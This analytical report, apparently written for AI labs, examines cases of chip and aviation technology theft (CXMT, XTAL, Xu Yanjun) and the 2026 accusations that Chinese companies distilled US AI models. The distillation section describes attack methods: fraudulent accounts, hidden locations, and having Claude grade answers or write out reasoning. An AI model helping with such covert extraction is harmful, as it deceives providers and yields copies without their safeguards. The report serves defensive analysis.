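South Korean prosecutors have described the conduct of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, in more detail. CXMT began in Hefei in 2016 with money from local governments and chip design firms, according to SamMobile (2025). It hired a former Samsung department head, surnamed Kim, to lead development. It then offered other Samsung engineers at least double their salaries after tax and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won (about $2 million), according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a Korean news report based on the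 JoongAng Ilbo newspaper.

Prosecutors say that CXMT had a written plan, called Project Hefei, from about August 2016. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, the plan was to obtain Samsung's process recipe by September, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish research by July 2017 and produce 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. Investigators found that in September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving for CXMT. Software that looks for unusual downloads would not have detected this. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe.

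If the plan is genuine, it closely resembles tasking because it has a target and a deadline, but the instruction came from a company. Prosecutors attribute the plan to CXMT's head of development. A former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon has said in a statement that CXMT's chief executive pressed former Samsung staff to bring the recipe.

The company was also more secretive than the opportunistic model predicts. According to 채, executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain", and some Korean recruits joined in the name of a fertiliser company or travelled to Hefei through other cities. Investigators working on a different leak discovered the theft in 2022, when they searched a server and found photographs of Samsung's recipe in a PowerPoint file. A victim that finds this much concealment cannot conclude from it alone that an intelligence service is involved.

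The prosecutions are still going on:

| Defendant | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kim, first head of development | Six years and a 200 million won fine on appeal; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets |
| Jeon, who planned equipment spending | Seven years in April 2026; admitted wrongdoing during his appeal |
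| Lee, who worked on lithography | Prosecutors asked for ten years on 3 December |
| Kang, tried with Lee | Prosecutors asked for seven years on 3 December |
| Four others tried with them | Prosecutors asked for three to 15 years |
| Park, who copied the recipe | In China, with an Interpol notice against him |

On 17 February 2027, the court plans to give its verdict on the six who are on trial together, according to another Korean report, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형* (진, 2026). The report also lists a five-year sentence that a former Samsung employee, apparently Jeon, received on appeal in October.

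Most of the defendants say that they didn't know the recipe was stolen, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memories. Lee's lawyer argued that no email, message or USB record connected him to the files. Jeon testified that CXMT's first recipe was poor until Park arrived. He also said the company would never have committed 1.5 trillion won to equipment in 2018 without a recipe certain to work. Jeon was hoping for a shorter sentence, so he had a reason to help the prosecution. But Park's notes and the photographs don't depend on Jeon's testimony, and they make it hard to believe that CXMT relied on memory alone, though it is less certain what each of the others knew.

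No Chinese official appears in these accounts. The court convicted Jeon of leaking a "national core technology" abroad, so the judges did not need to decide whether a government had ordered the leak. The theft was probably state-encouraged, since local governments had funded CXMT before Park copied anything. If their money did not influence the decision to take the recipe, the theft was opportunistic, even though a company planned it.

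### ASML, XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan

ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It also sells software that corrects the patterns so they print accurately. In January 2014 a former ASML engineer, Zongchang Yu, founded XTAL in Silicon Valley to make competing software, and a month later he founded Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing. The fullest account of the two companies is a 2022 Bloomberg investigation republished by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

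Yu hired engineers from his old division, who assured their managers that they would be working on unrelated technology. One of them took all two million lines of the software's source code. He put part of it on a server where about 30 engineers from XTAL and Dongfang could open it, according to ASML's forensic experts. By January 2016, XTAL had won a $27 million contract from Samsung. ASML said it had spent ten years and $100 million developing the technology, and its lawyer told the jury that the stolen material had shown XTAL which approaches did not work.

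The jury found against XTAL in November 2018. The final judgment was for $845 million, which ASML (2019) said it could not collect because XTAL was bankrupt. Two of the engineers later pleaded guilty to taking computer data, and neither went to prison. Yu had left for China before police came to arrest him.

ASML has given two accounts of who was behind the theft. During the trial, its lead lawyer called it "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". In April 2019, after a Dutch newspaper also linked the theft to the Chinese government, ASML's board (2019) said that the thieves had wanted to enrich themselves and that there was no evidence of direct Chinese government involvement. Each account suited the company at the time, because its lawyer wanted the jury to take the theft seriously and its management wanted to keep selling to China. In a press release that month (ASML, 2019),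 the chief executive said he resented any suggestion that the theft should affect ASML's business there.

The trial didn't settle the matter, because the judge told ASML's lawyers to concentrate on XTAL. Both accounts could be partly true. Yu may have wanted to get rich by supplying something the Chinese state would reward, without any official telling him to steal it. ASML's own lawyers alleged that he meant to use state incentive programmes.

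"State-backed" also oversimplifies Dongfang's ownership. Until 2019 a steel producer, China Oriental, held more than half of it through subsidiaries. China Oriental's chairman has held several Communist Party roles, but that does not make his company state-owned. ASML's lawyers said they had evidence that Dongfang received government money. Clearer public signs of official favour are the research agreement Dongfang signed with a state institute in 2015, the year of the thefts, and a later government award for promising firms. Because the award came after the thefts, it cannot show why anyone took the code. Dongfang says that it does its own research and respects intellectual property, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

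### Ownership compared with state direction

| Recipient | Does the state own or fund it? | Did the state want the technology? | Did the state order the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Yes, entirely, according to US prosecutors | Yes, DRAM was a published priority | No public evidence of an order; the court acquitted Jinhua itself |
| CXMT | Partly, through local governments | Yes, for the same reason | No public evidence; prosecutors blame company executives |
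| Dongfang Jingyuan | Disputed; a steel producer held the majority until 2019 | Yes, chipmaking was a priority | ASML's lawyers alleged a plot; ASML later said it had found no evidence of direct involvement |

Anna Puglisi, who has testified to the US Senate about Chinese technology theft, has a good argument for seeing more state direction than this. She told Bloomberg that such cases look anecdotal one at a time but together show the Chinese government's direction. In each one, a senior person left, recruited former colleagues and went to work on something the state wanted. But the $150 billion programme that China launched in 2014 to build up its chip industry gave many companies a reason to want the same secrets, and they could have behaved in the same way without orders.

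The evidence for a state order would be stronger if a theft had involved something the company could not do itself, such as a break-in by an intelligence service, or if the target had been of no use to the company. None of the three cases has either feature. Their absence is weaker evidence against an order in Jinhua's case than in the other two, because a state that wholly owns a company can instruct its managers in a meeting and leave no outside trace.

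### The staying power of a state-funded firm

These firms are more dangerous than an engineer acting alone, whether or not they act on state orders. Wang (2026) reports in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that a former SK Hynix employee was imprisoned for leaking image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit. Once such a person loses access, the attempt is usually over. CXMT could replace any engineer it lost, and it had a second head of development after Kim.

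Prosecutors say members of CXMT's second development team each received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years. Ten engineers at the higher figure would cost 30 billion won, about 2 percent of the 1.6 trillion won that Samsung spent developing the process. CXMT still had to build a factory and get the process working, so it saved much less than the other 98 percent. A firm with state funding can easily afford such offers, which look like ordinary salaries to an outsider. At the higher figure, one engineer's pay of about $2 million would exceed the entire budget that RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, the category in which it puts industrial espionage organisations, so a planner who relied on that budget would underestimate what a firm like CXMT can spend.

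These firms can also wait years for a stolen secret to become a product. Park copied the recipe in 2016, and in 2023 CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce this generation of DRAM. A start-up like Ding's would probably have run out of money long before that. Dongfang outlasted XTAL, which went bankrupt. The US government restricted exports to Dongfang in December 2024, according to Rhodium Group. But in 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange accepted Dongfang's application to raise 2.5 billion yuan (about $370 million), according to 证券时报's *东方晶源科创板IPO获受理 拟募资25亿元*.

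The firms, however, recruited engineers through pay offers and former colleagues, and the engineers took the secrets using hard drives, cloud storage and a notebook. None of the three cases depended on a network break-in, so cutting the victims' servers off from the internet would have done little to stop these thefts. A lab that expects this kind of attacker needs much the same controls as it would against an engineer acting alone, but it has to keep them up for years and look at whole teams as well as individuals.

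### Chip designers, suppliers and contractors at AI labs

AI developers that design their own chips employ people whom a firm like CXMT would want to hire. Chen, Yu and Kim had all been senior staff at the victim or one of its subsidiaries, and Chen and Yu recruited former colleagues. When a senior chip designer leaves, a lab should find out whether anyone has approached the rest of the team, and keep checking for some time afterwards. The new employer's name may not reveal the risk, because few lists of competitors would have included a fertiliser company.

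Park's 12 pages also show that a thief may need to take very little. A lab can't stop a designer from writing things down at home, but it can limit how many people see a complete design. By contrast, many thousands of Google employees could open its chip documents. Dividing up a design makes some faults harder to find, because engineers sometimes need to understand the whole design to find them.

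Better pay may help with the few people who need to see everything. The judges who sentenced Jeon doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and they counted this in his favour. 이데일리's *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형* (2026) describes a researcher who passed wafer-polishing technology and staff to a Chinese company after missing a promotion. A lab could match offers of three to five times the salary for a handful of designers, but not for everyone. Some will still leave and take much of what they know with them, and 이데일리's *삼성 엔지니어 사냥 나선 中…파격지원에 업계 '비상'* (2026) notes that companies find it hard to protect technology that is in an engineer's head.

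Suppliers are harder for a lab to watch because it doesn't see which of their employees are leaving. Korean prosecutors also accuse CXMT of obtaining SK Hynix's process technology through a subcontractor in 2020, according to Particle News' *South Korea indicts 10 over alleged Samsung DRAM secrets*. A lab that sends chip designs to a manufacturer could require the manufacturer to report when people on the project leave and to give each contractor only the part of the design it needs.

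A supplier's promises offer limited protection. UMC's IT department noticed the stolen files, but the executive running the project got around it by using laptops that weren't on the company network. A lab should ask suppliers to report such findings to someone outside the project and to include off-network computers in audits. The lab would be wise to do the same itself when it hires from competitors, since UMC paid the fine for what its recruits brought with them.

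The lab's first priority for protection depends on what the recipient can build. Samsung's recipe was valuable to CXMT because CXMT could build a factory to use it. A firm without access to a leading-edge factory would gain more from the software that runs on AI chips, which it could use without one. XTAL's engineers, for example, could open ASML's code as soon as they had it. Records of failed designs and experiments deserve protection too, because they can save a competitor years of work without leaving any trace in its product.

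## Intelligence services as thieves of technology

Unlike the thefts from Google, Apple, Tesla and the chip companies, the case of Xu Yanjun produced public proof that a Chinese official had asked for a company's technical information. Xu, an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), asked an engineer at GE Aviation for information about the fan blades in its jet engines. Investigators read his diary, messages and personnel form, so the case shows in unusual detail how an intelligence service goes about a theft.

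### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology, both military and commercial. The main public account of what he did is *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld his conviction.

Xu often introduced himself as "Qu Hui", a director of the Jiangsu Provincial Association for Science and Technology. Between 2013 and 2018 he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation specialists to give talks in China, and paid their travel costs and a fee. Before a visit, Xu met experts from Chinese state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics to go over the technology he wanted. The experts met the visitor, then judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. Xu also worked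 with other officers to hack or copy computers in guests' hotel rooms while the Ministry of State Security took the guests to dinner, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

David Zheng specialised in composite fan blades at GE Aviation in Ohio. In March 2017 a man who said he ran the Nanjing university's international office contacted him on LinkedIn and invited him to speak about composite materials in aircraft engines. Zheng replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip he downloaded five proprietary GE training documents without permission and saved them to his own computer. After the talk his host introduced "Qu Hui" and gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood had come from Xu.

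The FBI questioned Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. From then on the FBI scripted what he told Xu. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information, and Zheng sent him a two-page document with GE's consent. In February Xu asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work laptop. The MSS could have used that list to request documents by name instead of relying on Zheng to choose them.

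Xu then asked Zheng to bring the laptop to Europe. Bradley Hull, an FBI agent on the case, said in SpyCast's podcast interview *Tricked and Extradited* (2026) that the MSS planned to collect it in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI persuaded Xu to come to Brussels because Belgium had agreed to help and had a similar law on economic espionage. Belgian police arrested him there on 1 April 2018, along with another MSS officer. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and many blank memory cards.

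In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. A year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In November 2024 President Biden cut the sentence to time served on condition that Xu leave the country, according to the US Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024). Xu had served about six and a half years, counting from his arrest. The clemency was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

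### The evidence of direction

As in the Google case, prosecutors did not need to prove that a government had ordered the theft. An appeals court applied the same rule to another GE engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer's Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024). In Xu's case, investigators had proof of a government order anyway, much of it from his iCloud account, where he had backed up his phone for years.

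| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Where investigators got it |
|---|---|---|
| MSS personnel evaluation form | Xu was a serving intelligence officer | His iCloud account, under a search warrant |
| Diary of meetings with sources and payments to them | He ran and paid sources as part of his job | The same account |
| Requests for design information and a file directory | He chose what he wanted from Zheng | His messages to Zheng |
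| Complaint that he had government permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Brussels | The trip was official | His conversations with Zheng |
| Detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades | He was after specific technical answers | A photograph of a handwritten note, recovered after his arrest |

GE could have obtained almost none of this evidence on its own. It might have noticed that an employee had downloaded training documents without permission before a family visit to China, but an engineer looking for a new job could do the same. A company that won't act on such a download until it has proof that an intelligence service directed the employee will therefore usually wait too long. Even the FBI's evidence was incomplete, because someone remotely wiped the other officer's phone shortly after the arrests.

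Xu had given Zheng a standing invitation to return before Zheng began following the FBI's script, and he had been doing similar work for years. In 2013 Xu directed an insider at a French engine maker's Chinese plant to put malware on a visiting colleague's computer. He also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, and gave him the names of at least nine people in America as possible recruits. Ji sent back background reports on them and later joined the US Army. This history weakens the objection that the FBI created some of the evidence, although Xu did make his most specific requests while Zheng was following its script.

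Xu's operation was the opposite of Linwei Ding's on nearly all of the five questions. The MSS started it, chose the target and paid. Xu also had Chinese aviation experts who could tell him whether an answer was useful, whereas Ding had to guess what investors and employers would want. The payments were small compared with the value of the technology. The judge estimated the loss Xu intended at about $50 million, even though he assumed that a competing engine would take only 1 percent of GE's business for a single year.

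An AI researcher could easily receive the same kind of invitation. Xu needed design documents because nobody can explain in an hour how to make a fan blade that no other company has managed to copy. But a researcher could give away a training method while answering questions after a talk, leaving no download in the company's records. Zheng promised not to discuss proprietary information, but that did not alert GE to the meeting. Labs that ask staff to report paid invitations abroad would at least know that a meeting had taken place.

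The comparison is limited because Xu could ask state-owned aviation companies what they needed, while many of China's leading AI developers are private. The MSS could still recruit experts from these developers or from universities, but nobody has shown publicly that it has an equivalent arrangement for AI.

### Hackers who also work for themselves

The MSS's Jiangsu branch also stole aviation technology by hacking. A US Department of Justice indictment alleges that its employees, and hackers they directed, broke into companies' computers from January 2010 to May 2015. Dark Reading's *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign* reports that the group got into 13 companies, mainly looking for information on a jet engine that an American and a French company had developed for airliners. Two of the accused officers, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, also helped Xu recruit visiting experts.

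The security firm CrowdStrike concluded that MSS headquarters had tasked the Jiangsu branch with the attacks, and that the victims supplied parts for the C919, a Chinese airliner. One officer ran the hacking and another recruited insiders, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. CrowdStrike listed GE among the breached companies, and Xu's colleagues approached David Zheng two years after the alleged campaign ended. The state-directed model predicts such persistence, though it isn't known whether the hackers had failed to get what the MSS wanted.

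Local hackers and security researchers recruited by the branch carried out the break-ins. Liu Chunliang allegedly coordinated their work and paid for their infrastructure. An investigator who traced those payments would have found a private individual, even though officers were giving the orders. Unlike the evidence against Xu, these allegations have not been tested at trial.

Other MSS branches have allegedly hired whole companies. In a second indictment, the US Department of Justice accused employees of the firm Hainan Xiandun of hacking dozens of victims in the United States and elsewhere under the direction of MSS officers in Hainan province. Prosecutors said that the thefts benefited the government, state-owned companies and commercial sectors.

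Some contractors also steal for themselves. In July 2020 US prosecutors charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi with hacking companies around the world for more than ten years, sometimes for the MSS and sometimes for their own profit. In at least one case, prosecutors said, the pair threatened to publish a victim's source code unless the victim paid them in cryptocurrency. If the allegations are right, the same two people committed both state-directed and opportunistic thefts.

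Such a contractor may use the same malware whether or not an officer ordered the break-in. Technical evidence that links him to the MSS shows only that he sometimes works for it, and he may not have been doing so that day. A lab that has just blocked him therefore can't tell from the malware alone whether to expect another attempt.

### The public record on AI labs

As of December 2026, no state theft of a frontier AI model's weights has been publicly documented. No court or company has publicly shown that an intelligence service recruited an employee of a frontier lab. No state is known to have been behind the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, which RAND listed in 2024.

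The public record includes an intrusion and an attempted one, both at OpenAI. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If they were right, an opportunistic thief learned about the company's technology without reaching its weights. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had emailed malware to its employees, and that its security systems had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes.

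Current and former American officials often speak as if much more than this were happening. On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) presents it as part of a review of the whole intelligence system, so AI labs were only one of its subjects. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told the committee that "if you're [China's Ministry of State Security] today, you're looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counter-intelligence had fallen far behind.

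These arguments concern motive and readiness, and none of the remarks that Defense One reported identifies a lab that spies had entered or an employee they had recruited. In *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony for the hearing, Jones says that Chinese hacking is meant to let the country skip the slow research stages of new technologies, but his most recent example of the intelligence threat is a former Federal Reserve adviser convicted in 2026. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that a month before the hearing, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee that China has an extensive system for acquiring American technology.

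Feith's later testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, is more specific about the labs. He compares them with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated in the 1940s, and points out that today's researchers travel, change jobs and publish much more freely. He also describes an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a frontier model stolen from an American lab. His real examples, Ding and the distillation campaigns, did not involve stolen weights.

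The witnesses' argument about motive is still convincing, and some of them may know of classified cases they couldn't mention in public. The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, since a successful state-directed theft may never come to light. But the testimony gives labs no basis for estimating how many attacks there have been.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state-backed groups and ordinary criminals using Claude in cyber operations. They misused the model through its normal service, and Anthropic still has sole possession of the weights.

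### Spying on AI policy experts

The best-documented recent campaign targeted people who advise on AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to a "China-aligned" group that the security firm calls TA419. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military's use of Claude, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). In July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited people to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls.

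The first July messages contained no link. After a target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page, which passed the login through to Microsoft's real systems. A victim could enter a password, complete the second security check and notice nothing wrong, while the hackers captured the session and could use the account. One target, the former White House official Alex Engler, thought the email seemed slightly off and checked with others in the field. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether the group had got into anyone's account.

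The campaign had fewer than ten targets. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), Proofpoint saw an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports an interest in policy and not in technology, but the word "alone" allows for both. A policy analyst's mailbox might reveal what the US government plans to do about chip exports, but it would not contain model weights. Anthropic's only part in the February message was that the hackers used its name.

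The evidence of state direction is also much weaker than in Xu's case. Proofpoint relied on the group's malware, its servers and the match between its targets and the interests of Chinese intelligence. It did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government, which denies conducting cyber espionage. The evidence would fit either contractors working to order or contractors hoping to sell what they found.

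Labs still have reason to care about such campaigns because their policy staff correspond with the same experts. A service could learn from a stolen mailbox who works on which project, who is unhappy and who is about to travel. Ji collected background information for Xu on possible recruits. A lab that finds one of its policy accounts compromised should therefore warn the researchers named in the emails that someone may approach them.

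## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Linwei Ding and Xu Yanjun both sought information that companies kept private. But a competitor can distil a model using only the answers its developer sells to any customer, by training its own model on them. In 2026, American developers and then the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale, in violation of the developers' terms.

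### How it works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Engineers write prompts that cover the skill they want, collect the teacher's answers, throw out the bad ones and train the student on the rest. This can be a small project. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

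During training, the student is given a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next word. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the teacher used. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise *p*, and an increase from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the error from 2.3 to 0.7. After many of these adjustments, the student answers much as the teacher would. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it didn't choose. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen words, so their student learns less from each answer.

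Copyists can also have the teacher grade answers, then use the grades to train another model by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Worked reasoning is particularly valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

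The student learns the teacher's behaviour, mostly in the areas the prompts covered. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training recipe, and nobody can calculate the weights from the answers, because many different sets of weights could produce the same text. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Anthropic thinks the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to carry over. This is plausible because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, and a copyist has little reason to collect those.

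AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that uses it has usually had to hide its location.

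### The allegations from February to July 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a memo saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs and was using new methods to hide it. The committee quotes OpenAI as saying that most of the hostile distillation it saw appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model, and did not limit its complaint to China.

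Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing three companies on 23 February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20% | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
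| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three and accounts for about 1 percent of the exchanges, though one long piece of reasoning may be worth more than many short answers. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. It also had a reason to emphasize them, because it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same post that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

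In a White House memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no company.

That changed in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it performed at a world-class level. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kratsios added that legitimate distillation had a vital role in open AI development and that he objected to the large-scale, covert kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

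### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling US companies' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the six had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

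The advisory is unusually specific, so it can be checked. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before the alleged distillation ended.

| Source model listed for DeepSeek | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
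| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this is GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if it is GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this is GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

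About nine of the twelve models on the list came out too late to have helped train the original R1. The most likely explanation is that the agencies were using the names loosely. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and further versions of V3 until the end of that year, and those could have learned from most of the models on the list. But this doesn't explain the "mid-2025" end date, which is before three of the models were released. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024.

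The dates matter most for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That figure is for the original V3, and the only listed models that existed when DeepSeek trained it were GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version. DeepSeek may well have distilled those, but the other nine or so could not have added to the original V3's cost.

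Moonshot's list also has problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, and it counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. The claim about Kimi K3 is at least possible. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot released K3. That was too little time for Fable's answers to shape the main training run, but enough for Moonshot to use them in the final stages, especially if it could redirect its traffic as fast as MiniMax did.

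Despite these slips, the accusation may be true, since the agencies may have good intelligence behind a badly edited list. But the list itself isn't reliable evidence of which models were distilled from which.

### Beijing's reply and the doubters

The Chinese government has responded on the companies' behalf. China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In July the commerce ministry had flatly denied that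 Chinese companies distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to Georgetown University's CSET in its summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Those two positions are hard to reconcile, although the ministry could reply that Chinese firms distil only with permission.

The ministry's complaint about double standards is partly fair. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies are defending lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. PBS reports that the American start-up behind the coding tool Cursor built a product on one of Moonshot's models. This is a weaker example of a double standard, because Moonshot had published the model for others to use, so Cursor's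 maker needed no false accounts.

Another objection is that distillation only breaches a contract. A legal scholar at Xiangtan University, cited in Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), argues that the clauses against it are practically unenforceable. Copyright protects expression, and a distiller takes the model's capabilities. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants the government to treat distillation as industrial espionage, says it uses "steal" in a broad sense that includes conduct the law doesn't clearly cover. False identities are harder to excuse. A company that runs hundreds of accounts under invented names is deceiving the provider, however a court would classify the copying, whereas a researcher who publishes a paper about training on 5,000 of o1's answers may have broken OpenAI's terms but has not deceived anyone about it.

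It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. According to AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung calls its role "not decisive". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours a tough response, but acknowledged in spring 2026 that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

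The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' work. The scale shows that the companies found the answers useful, since MiniMax would hardly have taken 13 million of them otherwise, but it doesn't show what their models would have been like without them. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. This comparison understates their value, because distilled examples usually go into the last stages of training, where a little good data can change a model's behaviour a lot. Distillation probably gave these companies a cheap way to add particular skills, such as coding and using tools, to models they had to build themselves. Tests of Kimi K3 fit this view. British and American government evaluators found its hacking abilities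 significantly below those of other frontier models, despite its other strengths, according to Axios. A model that refuses to help with hacking also produces few answers on that subject for other models to learn from.

Some of the technical evidence for distillation is weaker than it sounds. Cheung reports that, in a test, researchers led by a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Qwen-Max to call itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. But a model could also learn to make such claims from the many chatbot answers that people have posted online. The absence of such claims would prove little too, because the US agencies say that MiniMax tried to make Anthropic's coding tool identify itself as a MiniMax product.

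### Who is behind it

The public evidence suggests that the companies initiated the distillation. Anthropic traced accounts to company researchers, and no government official appears in Anthropic's report or in the advisory's entries on the six companies.

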